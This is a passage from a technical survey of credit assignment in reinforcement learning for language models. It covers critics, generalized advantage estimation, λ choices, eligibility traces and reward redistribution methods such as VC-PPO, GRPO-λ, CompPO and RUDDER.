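The more accurately a critic predicts, the better it can combine information from rollouts with similar prefixes, and accuracy has been the main difficulty for language models. Engineers usually build a critic by copying a language model and replacing its output layer, which scores every possible next token, with a linear layer that produces a single number. The critic can then estimate the value of every prefix in a finished rollout in one pass.

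The critic learns to predict a target for each prefix by reducing the squared error between its prediction and the target. The simplest target is the rollout's final reward. Other targets mix in the critic's own predictions at later prefixes. When rewards are 0 or 1, the critic can instead learn as a classifier that outputs the probability of success. In *LE CRITIQUE*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) saw a small improvement from this change in early experiments, and *Start Classifying* (2026) bases its method on replacing regression with classification.

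A critic about as large as the policy adds a lot of computation and memory use. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) estimate that PPO needs 80% more computation than GRPO for the same rollouts, because the critic must also process and train on every token. Dropping the critic and its optimizer state frees close to half of a run's memory, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026).

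### Baseline and bootstrap target

A critic can do two separate jobs. As a baseline, its prediction for the current prefix is subtracted from the actual reward, so a token's credit is R − V(prefix). As a bootstrap target, its prediction for the next prefix stands in for the reward, so the credit is V(next prefix) − V(prefix). Generalized advantage estimation covers both cases and everything between them by adding up TD errors:

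Âₜ = δₜ + λ δₜ₊₁ + λ² δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 1, the critic's later predictions cancel, so it serves only as a baseline. At λ = 0, only the one-step bootstrapped credit remains.

In the A/B example, suppose the critic is right everywhere except after A, where it predicts 0.1 instead of 0.8. When the critic is used as a baseline, the credit for A is still R − 0.5. The formatting token that follows A gets R − 0.1, which averages +0.7 whether the token is c or d. The expected update for that token is therefore still zero, but its variance after A rises from 0.04 to 0.16. More rollouts would average out this added noise.

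With bootstrapping, the same error gives A a credit of 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 and B a credit of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. Training then favors B, although A leads to a right answer four times as often. More rollouts only make the update more consistently wrong, and only a better critic removes this bias.

Bootstrapping is still appealing because even a perfect critic leaves a lot of noise when used only as a baseline. The formatting token after A would get a credit of +0.2 or −0.8 depending on the answer that came later, while bootstrapping with the same critic would give it exactly zero.

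The guarantee for baselines also depends on when the critic is updated. If the trainer updates the critic on a rollout before computing that rollout's credit, the rollout's outcome leaks into its baseline. Venkatraman and colleagues therefore compute all credits for a rollout before adding it to the critic's training data.

### From preference training to critic-free methods

Critics were a standard part of training from human preferences, including for OpenAI's InstructGPT and Meta's Llama 2. In this training, a learned reward model scores each complete response, and PPO trains the policy to increase that score. The reward model seemed a natural starting point for the critic because it was already a language model with a scalar output. Its graded scores, for example between −4 and 4, also carried more information than a pass or fail.

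Verifiable rewards on long reasoning problems took away much of this support. A checker returns only 0 or 1, and a critic must predict that result thousands of tokens before the response ends. GRPO's group average needs no training, so it avoids the problem of a poorly trained critic. Venkatraman and colleagues say researchers moved to critic-free methods because running a second model is a burden and because group averages work better than a poorly fitted critic. They also observe that DeepSeek-R1, which made critic-free training popular, tested PPO on long responses only at λ = 0.95 and λ = 1. That comparison is weak evidence about how a carefully tuned critic would perform.

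### Reward-model initialisation and sparse targets

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied the failure in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with a rule-based checker. Under plain PPO, the responses soon became much shorter and the scores fell. The model ended at 5.6% on problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, compared with 35.8% under GRPO.

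The checker graded only the answer and did not favour short responses, so the researchers examined the advantages and found that earlier tokens tended to have higher ones. The researchers traced this pattern to the reward model used to initialise the critic. A reward model learns to score complete responses, and it gives unfinished text a lower score the shorter the text is. As a critic, it therefore predicts higher values as a response gets longer, whatever the quality of the reasoning. Every token then looks like a small improvement, and generalized advantage estimation adds up these small errors over the tokens that follow. After the researchers pretrained the critic, the responses no longer collapsed, which supports the diagnosis.

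The critic's training targets were also a problem. At λ = 0.95, a common default that came from simulated robots and Atari games, the final reward has a weight of about 0.006 in the target for a prefix 100 tokens earlier. Further back, the critic learns almost entirely from its own predictions, which were already biased. Setting λ to 1 avoids this but leaves few independent labels. A batch of 128 rollouts with 10,000 tokens each has 1.28 million pairs of prefix and target but only 128 outcomes, most of which are zero on hard problems.

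The repaired method, VC-PPO, makes two changes:

1. It freezes the policy, samples responses and trains the critic on their final rewards until its loss settles. Only then does policy training begin.
2. It uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a lower λ, such as 0.95, for the policy's advantages.

Critic pretraining alone raised the AIME score from 5.6% to 29.4%, and both changes together raised it to 41.9%. Scores also varied with the length of pretraining. After 100 steps of policy training, they were 20.6%, 30.1% and 25.1% with critics pretrained for 50, 100 and 150 steps, respectively. In a separate comparison with longer responses, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on AIME and GRPO scored 38.9%, but the two were nearly level on science questions and programming problems.

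Once the critic was reasonable, some bootstrapping in the policy's advantages helped. A policy λ of 0.99 gave 41.9%, compared with 29.4% for a λ of 1. With λ below 1, the credit includes predictions at later prefixes, which depend on the current token, so errors in those predictions can bias the credit, as the faulty prediction after A shows. Yuan, Yue and colleagues' derivation that any value function can be used without adding bias therefore holds only for the prediction they subtract. Their gain is better understood as a trade of a little bias for much less noise.

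The same group at ByteDance extended the recipe in *VAPO* (2025), which combined seven changes to PPO and scored 60 on AIME 2024, against 5 for plain PPO. The score fell to 11 without critic pretraining and to 33 with a single λ. VAPO also beat DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, by 10 points. Part of that lead came not from the critic but from an imitation term that trains the model directly on its own correct answers. Without that term, VAPO scored 54, 4 points above DAPO.

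### Whether a single forward pass is enough

Shan and colleagues argue that better training cannot fully solve the problem, because a critic that predicts a value in one pass may be unable to represent the value function at all. The argument comes from complexity theory:

1. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer of fixed depth, with limited numerical precision and a width that grows only polynomially with its input, can in one pass solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that circuits of constant depth can solve.
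2. Guhao Feng and Han Zhong showed how to turn any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P) into a Markov decision process whose optimal value function is as hard to compute as the original problem.
3. If the original problem is among the hardest in P, and if TC⁰ is smaller than P, as most theorists believe, then the value function lies outside TC⁰. No one-pass critic can represent it, however large it is within those limits.
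4. A transformer that writes out enough intermediate steps can solve every problem in P, so a critic that reasons before it answers escapes the limit.

The theorem applies to decision processes constructed for the proof, and nobody has shown that partial solutions to mathematics or coding problems are as hard to value. It also concerns the optimal value function, while a critic in training must predict how often the current, imperfect policy will succeed. A usable critic only needs to approximate that probability, and a model that can't compute a function exactly on every input may still approximate it well on most. The limit also concerns growth with input length, so it doesn't establish whether a particular critic fails at 8,000 tokens. Finally, the way around the limit in the last step may require far more intermediate reasoning than is practical in training, as Shan and colleagues acknowledge.

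Their experiment tests the argument's prediction that larger one-pass critics should be barely better than small ones. They froze Qwen3-8B-Base as the policy and trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success, using ten random seeds for each size. The test set had 14,190 prefixes from 1,024 problems, and the average reward of 16 fresh continuations served as the true value of each prefix. The error was almost the same at every size, as predicted, but it varied sharply between seeds. Unstable training explains this variation, and the small number of independent outcomes might too, but a limit on what the architecture can represent does not. The experiment therefore shows that enlarging a one-pass critic did not help with this recipe, but not why.

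### Critics that reason before scoring

The proposed fix, GenAC, keeps the critic's ordinary language output. The critic receives the problem and a partial solution, writes a short analysis, and ends with an integer from 0 to 10, which the trainer converts to a value between 0 and 1. Its prompt also includes the policy's size and recent average success rate, because the value of a partial solution depends on which policy will finish it. GenAC splits each response into segments of about 120 tokens and gives all tokens in a segment the same value, because writing an analysis for every token would take too much compute.

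The critic first imitates about 12,800 analyses written by GPT-5. It then trains with reinforcement learning on the reward 1 − (R − v)², where v is its prediction and R is the actual outcome. GPT-5 itself was a poor critic, with a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8B critic. Being able to judge whether a solution is right doesn't necessarily make a model good at predicting how often a weaker model will finish it.

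Generative critics had lower error than one-pass critics at every size, improved as they grew, and varied much less between seeds. They were also better at comparing actions, which credit assignment requires. When Shan and colleagues sampled two candidate segments from the same prefix, the one-pass critic identified the better one 60% of the time and the generative critic 71%. With eight candidates, the rates fell to 20% and 33%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

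The gains in the policy were modest. After 200 steps of training Qwen3-8B-Base, GenAC averaged 51.9% over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.9% for VC-PPO and 50.0% for GRPO. The GenAC result comes from a single run, and the other two are averages of three runs. GenAC's lead over VC-PPO came mostly from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, and it was slightly behind on three of the other four. Each iteration also needed 2.1 times the computation of PPO and 3.8 times that of GRPO. The researchers show that coarser segments would reduce this computation, but they did not test whether GRPO would catch up if given the same amount.

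### Critics with privileged information

A critic runs only during training, so it can receive information that the policy will never have. Venkatraman and colleagues call such a critic a privileged value function. The extra information must meet the same independence condition as the inputs to any other baseline. A reference answer and the other rollouts for the prompt meet this condition, but the current rollout's reward and any later feedback from the environment do not.

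In four experiments with Qwen3-4B, the critic was trained on final rewards with λ set to 1. The critic was therefore only a baseline, and extra information could help only by reducing noise.

| Experiment | Rollouts per prompt | Extra input to the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym, a mix of generated puzzles | 1 | Correct answer |
| Reasoning Gym | 8 | Correct answer |
| CodeIO, predicting program inputs and outputs | 4 | The other three rollouts and their rewards |
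| Sudoku, one cell per turn | 4 | The solved grid |

The privileged critic led to the highest training reward in all four experiments. On CodeIO, the ordinary critic did slightly worse than a plain group average. The privileged critic's gain was largest on Sudoku. A critic without the solution has to work out whether a half-filled grid can still be completed, and much of that work is solving the puzzle. A critic with the solution only has to compare the grid with it. The privileged critic's predictions also explained more of the variation in rewards in every experiment, and the improvement was again largest on Sudoku.

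A perfect critic would gain nothing from any of these inputs, because the prompt already determines the correct answer and, under a fixed policy, the other rollouts carry no information about how this one will end. The gains therefore measure how far an ordinary critic falls short of what it could infer from the prefix. They could mean that one pass is too little computation for some value predictions, but they could also mean that the critic was undertrained, since it had only 20 updates before policy training began.

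The ordinary and privileged critics had identical computing resources, so the comparison between them is fair. The comparison with the group average is less fair because the critic runs used more eight-GPU machines (six versus four on Sudoku, and four versus two on Reasoning Gym). The evidence is also limited to two or three seeds and one small model.

### Mixing the group average with the critic

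Early in training a critic knows little, while the group average is useful from the first batch. TETHER, the other method in *LE CRITIQUE*, combines them in a weighted baseline:

baseline = (1 − ρ) · average reward of the other rollouts + ρ · V(prefix)

The weight ρ starts at zero. After each batch, the trainer finds the ρ that would have made the baseline closest to the actual rewards and blends it into a running average. It uses this average only on the next batch, because fitting and using ρ on the same batch would make each baseline depend on its own rollout's reward. For example, if the other rollouts average a reward of 0.5, the critic predicts 0.9 at a given token and ρ is 0.25, then the baseline is 0.6, and the token gets a credit of +0.4 if the rollout succeeds with a reward of 1.

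TETHER outperformed the ordinary critic on Reasoning Gym, CodeIO, Sudoku and MiniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems. It beat the group average on Reasoning Gym and MiniF2F, matched it on CodeIO and did worse on Sudoku. The value of ρ settled highest on Sudoku, even though the critic alone had done worst there. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that a poor critic damages the policy early on and that the damage compounds, so a critic that later becomes accurate can't make up for it.

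EVPO, a related method, uses the critic for a batch if the critic's predictions explain any of the variation in rewards, and the group average otherwise. With a perfectly fitted weight, a mixture of the two predicts rewards at least as well as the better one alone. In practice the fitted weight is noisy and lags behind changes in the critic, so EVPO may do better when batches are small or the critic changes quickly.

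### Truncated episodes

When an agent acts over many turns, a crash or lost connection may stop an episode before its outcome is known, a problem that short mathematics answers avoid. Classical theory recommends bootstrapping, which uses the critic's prediction for the last state in place of the missing outcome. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (Beechey, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) compared this with assigning a value of zero to whatever would have followed. For a 7B model trained to operate Android phones on eight tasks, assigning zero led to faster learning and higher final success than using the critic's estimate.

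The rule is biased because some interrupted episodes would have succeeded, but the bias is deliberate. Beechey and colleagues suggest that a predictable pessimistic error may be safer than an unreliable estimate. Their choice of tasks may also have helped. They picked ones on which the initial model succeeded only some of the time, so zero was probably not far from the true value at first, but the error would grow as the agent improved.

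In a related test, the policy collapsed immediately when the critic's output layer started with random weights and the critic had no warm-up. This happened in part because a random critic can predict values outside the possible range of 0 to 1. Starting every prediction at 0.1 prevented the collapse, even without warm-up.

### Critics in production models

Agent training has also given developers a practical reason to bring critics back. GRPO can't compute credit until the slowest rollout in a group finishes, and agent episodes vary widely in length. By then, the policy may differ from the version that generated the faster rollouts. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li et al., 2026) introduces SAO, which samples one rollout per prompt and trains on it as soon as it arrives. With no group to average over, SAO depends on its critic. Z.AI used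 SAO in the agent training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

SAO pretrains the critic on much more data than usual and updates it twice for each policy update. It also freezes the critic's attention layers, because they caused unstable gradients in pilot runs. After training with SAO, the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B resolved 29.8% of the software issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 27.0% after training with GRPO under the same clipping rule and 23.0% before training. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems, it scored 74.8% with SAO and 70.8% with GRPO. Replacing the critic with a running average of each prompt's last eight rewards gave much worse results, which suggests that the critic contributed to the gain.

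SAO also skips tool output when it computes TD errors. For the last token of an action, it uses the critic's value at the first token of the next action. Hou and colleagues say that this filters out the randomness of the environment. It does avoid training on predictions made partway through a tool's reply, but the value at the next action already reflects what the tool returned. If a network request times out and the chance of success drops, the last token of the request still gets a negative TD error.

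SAO's pretrained critic is not public, and *Li2SAO* (2026) reproduced the method without it. GRPO did better on single-turn reasoning, while the critic-based method did better on multi-turn agent tasks. The critic-based method lagged well behind early in training, before its critic had learned much. To fix this, *Li2SAO* proposes training the policy on group averages while the critic is new, then switching to single rollouts and generalized advantage estimation. TETHER makes a similar change gradually.

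The KwaiKAT team also kept a critic for its coding agent. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes PPO with an asymmetric critic, which receives information the policy does not, and what the team calls hindsight-augmented value estimation. Whether this biases the credit depends on what the hindsight contains. If it included the rollout's own final reward, it would break the condition for privileged critics. The critic could then return that reward for every prefix, and the credit for every token would fall to zero under either of the critic's jobs. KAT-Coder-V2.5 came second on SWE-Bench Pro among the models its developers compared, but this is weak evidence about the critic because the score reflects the whole pipeline, including new training environments and distillation from several specialised models.

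## Eligibility traces, the λ-return and where a final reward reaches

When training uses a critic, the parameter λ controls how much of each token's credit comes from the critic's predictions and how much comes from the final reward. It goes back to Sutton's 1988 work on TD learning, and classical reinforcement learning defines it in two equivalent ways. The forward view averages over everything that followed a state, and the backward view sends each TD error back to the states that came before it.

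### Two routes to the same update

Number the tokens of a rollout from 1 to T, and let sₜ be the prefix just before token t. The trainer has many possible estimates of the reward that will follow sₜ: the critic's value one token later, its value two tokens later, and so on up to the actual reward R. The λ-return is a weighted average of them all:

(1 − λ) · [ V(sₜ₊₁) + λ V(sₜ₊₂) + … + λ^(T−t−1) V(s_T) ] + λ^(T−t) · R

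The weights add up to 1. At λ = 0 only V(sₜ₊₁) remains, which is the TD(0) target, and at λ = 1 only R remains.

In the A/B example, suppose the rollout is A, c, right, the critic predicts the true values, and λ is 0.5. The λ-return for the prompt is 0.5 · 0.8 + 0.25 · 0.8 + 0.25 · 1 = 0.85. The critic's value for the prompt is 0.5, so the update raises it in proportion to the difference, +0.35. The same calculation gives differences of +0.10 for the prefix A and +0.20 for the prefix A-c.

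The backward view produces these numbers without averaging any returns. It gives each state an eligibility trace, a number that records how recently the agent visited it. The trace is 1 at the visit and is multiplied by λ at every later step. The trainer applies each TD error to every state visited so far, in proportion to that state's current trace. The three TD errors in this rollout are 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

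| TD error | Update to prompt | Update to A | Update to A-c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1: +0.3 | 1 · 0.3 = 0.30 | | |
| Token 2: 0 | 0.5 · 0 = 0 | 1 · 0 = 0 | |
| Token 3: +0.2 | 0.25 · 0.2 = 0.05 | 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.10 | 1 · 0.2 = 0.20 |
| Total | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The totals match the forward view, and they always do if the trainer holds the value estimates fixed during the rollout. (These estimates were already right, so the updates are sampling noise that averages to zero over many rollouts.)

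Traces were attractive in classical reinforcement learning because an agent could learn at every step without storing the episode or waiting for it to end. A language model trainer usually has the complete rollout before updating the model, so this advantage mostly disappears, but the trainer still has to choose λ.

### Generalized advantage estimation

GAE applies the same average to advantages. A one-step estimate of a token's advantage is its TD error δₜ = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ). A two-step estimate is V(sₜ₊₂) − V(sₜ), which equals δₜ + δₜ₊₁ because V(sₜ₊₁) cancels. The k-step estimate is the sum of k consecutive TD errors, and the estimate that runs to the end of the rollout is R − V(sₜ).

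Now weight the k-step estimate by (1 − λ)λ^(k−1), as in the λ-return. The error δₜ₊₂, for example, appears in every estimate of three or more steps, so its total weight is (1 − λ)(λ² + λ³ + …) = λ². Collecting terms in this way gives the formula from the previous section:

Âₜ = δₜ + λ δₜ₊₁ + λ² δₜ₊₂ + …

This equals the λ-return minus V(sₜ). The trainer computes it backwards from the last token using Âₜ = δₜ + λ Âₜ₊₁. With a perfect critic, the credits for A, c, right are as follows.

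| λ | Token 1 (A) | Token 2 (c) | Token 3 (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

At λ = 0 the credits are the exact advantages. As λ rises, the formatting token's credit includes a growing share of the luck in the answer that follows it. At λ = 0.5, A's credit is 0.35 if the answer is right and 0.3 − 0.25 · 0.8 = 0.1 if it is wrong. Right answers follow A 80% of the time, so the average is still 0.3. With a perfect critic, λ changes the noise in the credits but not their average.

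This changes when the critic is imperfect, like the one in the previous section that predicts 0.1 instead of 0.8 after A. The TD error for A is −0.4, and the next one averages +0.7 as the prediction is corrected. A's average credit is therefore −0.4 + 0.7λ, compared with −0.3 for B. Training favours A once λ exceeds about 0.14, so a small λ is enough to correct an error that lasts for one token.

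Errors that last longer are harder to correct. Suppose the critic keeps predicting 0.1 until the answer appears, 100 tokens after A. The +0.7 correction then has weight λ¹⁰⁰. At λ = 0.95 that weight is 0.006, and A's average credit is −0.396, almost as wrong as with no mixing. At λ = 1 the average credit is +0.3, which is correct.

### How far the reward reaches

The final reward contributes directly to a token's credit with weight λ^(T−t), which shrinks exponentially with the token's distance from the end. At λ = 0.95, the weight halves every 13 or 14 tokens.

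| λ | 100 tokens from the end | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.006 | less than 10⁻²² | 0 in practice |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 0 in practice |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

At λ = 0.95, nearly all tokens in a 10,000-token response therefore get no direct signal from the checker. Their credit consists of changes in the critic's predictions over about the next hundred tokens. This need not hurt if the critic is good, since it has already learned from many rewards which prefixes tend to succeed, but any errors in its predictions carry over into the credit.

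This dependence can be worth accepting because it reduces noise. With a perfect critic, the variance of a token's credit is the sum of the variances of its own TD error and all later ones, with each variance multiplied by λ² for every step of distance. If the TD errors are all about equally noisy, the credit has about 10 times the variance of a single TD error at λ = 0.95 and about 50 times at λ = 0.99. At λ = 1, it includes the full variance of every TD error in the rest of the response.

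The original formula has γλ where this one has λ, because language model training usually sets γ to 1. Tran and colleagues explain that this choice avoids penalising long completions relative to short ones. Lowering γ would change the goal of training, whereas λ affects only how the advantage is estimated. At γ = 0.999, a reward of 1 for a right answer would shrink to 0.37 after 1,000 tokens and 0.00005 after 10,000.

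### What the λ sweeps found

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives λ = 0.95 as a common default for fine-tuning language models, and the PPO baseline in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) still uses that value, with γ = 1. According to *Trust the Critic More* (2026), methods for verifiable rewards now estimate the advantage with λ at about 1.

Yuan and colleagues tested four values of the policy's λ in VC-PPO, whose critic always trains at λ = 1:

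| Policy λ | AIME (mathematics) | GPQA (science) | Codeforces (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% | 48.1% | 11.7% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% | 48.7% | 12.8% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% | 48.3% | 11.4% |
| 1.0 | 29.4% | 46.9% | 8.4% |

Raising λ from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the reward's direct weight at 100 tokens about sixtyfold, yet the scores barely change. The pretrained critic was evidently good enough to pass information about the reward back to earlier tokens. Setting λ to 1 gave the worst scores on all three tests, which suggests that noise was a bigger problem here than errors in the critic.

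With a fixed λ, the final reward's direct weight on the first token shrinks as the response gets longer. *VAPO* keeps that weight at about exp(−1/α) by setting λ = 1 − 1/(αL) for a response of L tokens. It uses α = 0.05, so for 10,000 tokens λ is 0.998 and the weight on the first token is about 2 in a billion. The reward's reach therefore grows with the response, to about 5% of its length, and earlier tokens rely on the critic. Removing the rule lowered the AIME score from 60 to 45, a larger drop than from removing any of *VAPO*'s other changes except the two that concern the critic's training.

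*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) applies the same rule with α = 0.4, which keeps about 8% of the reward's weight on the first token. It compares this rule with fixed λ values of 0.99 and 1. With λ = 0.99, the policy fitted the training problems fastest, but its performance on held-out problems then declined markedly. With λ = 1, it avoided the decline but learned more slowly. The length-adaptive rule gave the best trade-off. The decline at 0.99 is consistent with the policy learning to exploit systematic errors in the critic, though another kind of overfitting could also explain it.

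Venkatraman and colleagues kept λ at 1 and advise against lower values when training language models, because they introduce bias unless the critic is perfectly fitted.

In both comparisons that included λ = 1, a value somewhat below 1 nevertheless worked better. The best value probably depends on the critic, since a more accurate critic leaves less reason to wait for the reward. *Trust the Critic More* uses λ = 0, so only the last token's credit contains the actual reward. The aim is to train on some problems without the final reward.

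### Traces without a critic

The backward view also applies to the policy update. Write gₜ for the gradient of token t's log-probability. The policy gradient with GAE is the sum of Âₜ gₜ over the rollout. Collecting the terms by TD error instead of by token turns it into

Σₜ δₜ eₜ , where eₜ = gₜ + λ eₜ₋₁

Here the trace eₜ is a decaying sum of past gradients instead of a number. Hajime Kimura and Shigenobu Kobayashi studied such traces in 1998, and Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues applied them to GRPO in *GRPO-λ* (2025). They argued that GRPO needs something like GAE because its group average estimates only the value of the prompt and so becomes less accurate for later prefixes. GRPO has no critic to supply TD errors, so they replaced every δₜ with the rollout's single GRPO advantage Â.

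That replacement removes what made the trace informative. With one constant, the update is Â times the sum of all the traces. Token j's gradient enters the trace at its own position with weight 1, at the next position with weight λ, and so on to the end, so its total weight is

wⱼ = 1 + λ + λ² + … + λ^(T−j) = (1 − λ^(T−j+1)) / (1 − λ)

This weight depends only on how many tokens come after j. At λ = 0.99 it is within 1% of 100 for all but roughly the last 460 tokens, then falls to 1 at the final token. For a long response, the method is GRPO with a much larger gradient and less weight on the ending.

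In the A/B example with λ = 0.5, the weights are 1.75, 1.5 and 1. Multiplying the outcome-only credit of +0.5 by these weights gives +0.875, +0.75 and +0.5 for A, c, right, and the same numbers with minus signs for A, c, wrong. The formatting token's credit is still pure noise, and is now larger. Putting Â in place of each TD error counts the same outcome once for every token, whereas exact advantages divide up a fixed total.

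The meaning of λ also reverses between GAE and GRPO-λ. In GAE, λ = 1 credits every token with the actual outcome, and λ = 0 relies on the critic alone. In GRPO-λ, λ = 0 gives GRPO, which already credits every token equally with the outcome. Raising λ adds no information and only gives earlier tokens more weight relative to later ones. At λ = 1, the first of 1,000 tokens would get 1,000 times the weight of the last.

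There are two qualifications. First, when response lengths vary, the number of remaining tokens depends partly on the current token, since a token can lead to a longer continuation. The weights then violate the requirement that a baseline not depend on the current token, which slightly biases the update. Second, clipping makes the real update less regular than the formula. Parthasarathi and colleagues put the trace inside PPO's probability ratio, so each token's ratio also includes the ratios of earlier tokens, raised to powers of λ. A change in one token can then push many later ratios past the clipping limits. Whether this happens depends on how far the policy has moved since sampling, so it doesn't show which tokens helped either.

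### What the gains come from

Training rewards on mathematics problems were 30–40% higher with GRPO-λ than with GRPO. On five benchmarks, averaged over four training datasets, the gains over GRPO were 1.2 and 2.8 points for two models with 1.5 billion parameters, 5.8 points for one with 3 billion and 2.2 points for one with 7 billion.

Position weights explain little of this, because a variant with the opposite pattern did about as well. That variant multiplies token t's loss by 1 + λ + … + λᵗ, which starts near 1 and grows towards 100. Parthasarathi and colleagues found that their results were less sensitive to the choice between the two variants than to any other setting they tested.

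Other differences between the methods could have mattered more. GRPO-λ raises every advantage below −0.1 to −0.1, a setting listed only for that method. In a group with four right and four wrong answers, GRPO's credits are +1 and −1, while GRPO-λ's are +1 and −0.1, so GRPO-λ learns almost entirely from successes. Its gradients are also larger, and its policy moved further from the reference model, as it would with a higher learning rate. The trainer cut off responses at 768 tokens for the 7B model and 256 for the others, so the experiments hardly test long-range credit.

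The complete results are also mixed. When Parthasarathi and colleagues trained a distilled 1.5B model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, all eight versions of GRPO-λ did worse than GRPO.

Mou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR*, retested GRPO-λ without the limit on negative advantages. They measured the share of problems a model solved at least once in 16 attempts. GRPO-λ scored slightly below GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B and 1.4 points below it on Qwen3-8B, but about 5 points above it on Qwen3-4B with λ = 0.99. These results only weakly support a general benefit.

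Their own method, S-trace, lets a token receive credit from later tokens whose ratios are within PPO's clipping limits, even when clipping blocks the token's own gradient. It gives this extra credit only to the 20% of tokens in each rollout where the model was most uncertain about what to write. Every token keeps its ordinary GRPO credit. Ignoring clipping, an uncertain token far from the end has a weight of 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …, or about 10, at λ = 0.9, while tokens outside the 20% have a weight of 1. Uncertainty is more informative than position, because a choice that the model was nearly certain of can't have changed the outcome much. But an uncertain token gets the extra weight whether or not it helped.

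S-trace beat GRPO by 1.8 points with the 1.7B model, 6.2 with the 4B and 2.6 with the 8B. When Mou and colleagues chose the 20% of tokens at random, the 4B model scored 61.1%, compared with 64.7% when they chose the uncertain tokens and 58.5% with GRPO. So random selection gave about 40% of the gain. With the 8B model, S-trace scored 11 points below GRPO on AIME 2024 and 15 points above it on AIME 2025, though each test has only 30 problems.

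Response length may explain part of the rest. S-trace shortened responses faster than any other method compared, and the trainer cut off responses at 2,048 tokens for the two smaller models and 3,072 for the 8B model. Shorter responses are more likely to finish within such a limit, even if credit assignment is no better. Mou and colleagues attribute the shortening to giving earlier tokens more credit, because they think useless tokens tend to come near the end. They did not test whether the gains hold with a much higher limit.

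Mou and colleagues also prove a bound on the difference between S-trace's update and that of a plain critic-free trace. The plain trace is a set of position weights, so the bound does not guarantee that the credit is close to the true advantages.

### A trace that follows attention

Shi and colleagues keep the critic and change how quickly the trace decays. In their method, CompPO, the decay at each token depends on the model's attention, the weights with which a transformer draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. The reasoning is that a conclusion may depend on a substitution made hundreds of tokens earlier, while ordinary GAE considers only distance. For each token, CompPO works as follows:

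1. It takes the attention weights over all earlier tokens in the model's last layer and adds up their squares. The sum is high when attention is concentrated on a few tokens.
2. It rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1 and turns it into a gate κₜ, which in practice ranges from about 0.2 to 0.8.
3. It uses the gate both in the TD error and in the trace:

δₜ = rₜ + κₜ V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) , Âₜ = δₜ + λ κₜ Âₜ₊₁

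Tokens with concentrated attention thus pass more of the later credit back to the tokens before them. Credit still moves one token at a time, so it can't jump to the early substitution. Shi and colleagues treat attention only as a signal that might improve the estimate, not as an explanation of what caused the reward.

CompPO also adds a small critic that reuses the policy's internal activations and attention. To separate the gate's effect from the critic's, Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each combination of gate and critic, using five random seeds. The control was a gate fixed at the average of 0.61. Accuracy on 500 held-out mathematics problems at the end of training was as follows.

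| | Standard critic | CompPO's critic |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed gate | 52.6% | 56.4% |
| Attention gate | 55.2% | 61.4% |

GRPO reached 53.8%. The attention gate added 2.6 points with the standard critic and 5.0 with the new one, so the gate and the new critic work better together. The standard critic's predictions were worse than a constant guess, which limits how much any trace could help when using them.

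Two controls show how much of the 5.0 points comes from matching each gate to its own token. Shuffling the gates among positions gave 58.7%, and a schedule that used only the average gate for each part of the response gave 59.7%. Random variation in the gates accounts for 2.3 points over the fixed gate, and the average pattern over the response accounts for another 1.0. Only the remaining 1.7 points depend on the attention in the particular rollout, a small effect that was consistent across seeds.

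The gates are so small that the result is hard to interpret as long-range credit. With λ at 0.95 and the average gate, the trace shrinks by a factor of 0.58 per token, so the final reward's direct weight falls to 0.004 after 10 tokens. Ordinary GAE at 0.95 takes more than 100 tokens to fall as far. The gate also multiplies the next value in the critic's target, so it acts like a heavy discount. Even if every gate were at its upper limit of 0.8, the target for a prefix 100 tokens before the end would be practically zero for both right and wrong answers. Responses could be up to 16,000 tokens long, so the credit for early tokens must come from how the critic's predictions deviate from these targets. The experiments don't identify what that signal is.

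The fixed-gate control has the same problem, because a constant gate of 0.61 is a poor setting for long responses. Ordinary PPO was stable in 3 of 12 runs and CompPO in 10 of 12, but neither had a critic warm-up, and VC-PPO had already shown how badly PPO does without one. The controlled comparison does not include a gate of 1 with λ close to 1, the region that did best in the sweeps, so it does not show whether a trace that follows attention is better than one that barely decays.

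## Return decomposition and reward redistribution, from RUDDER to process rewards

Critics and eligibility traces leave the reward at the end of the rollout and pass information about it back to earlier steps. Return decomposition instead divides the reward among those steps, so the learning algorithm has less information to pass back.

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) gave the idea its standard form. It proves that the number of updates TD learning needs to correct its errors grows exponentially with the reward delay, and that under Monte Carlo learning one delayed reward can add noise to exponentially many value estimates. To avoid both problems, it redistributes the rewards so that no delay remains.

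### How RUDDER divides a return

1. The agent plays complete episodes, and a buffer keeps those whose return was surprising.
2. An LSTM, a recurrent network that reads an episode one step at a time and keeps a memory of it, learns to predict the final return at every step.
3. Each step gets a new reward, equal to the change in the prediction at that step.
4. The gap between the actual return and the last prediction becomes one more reward at the end.
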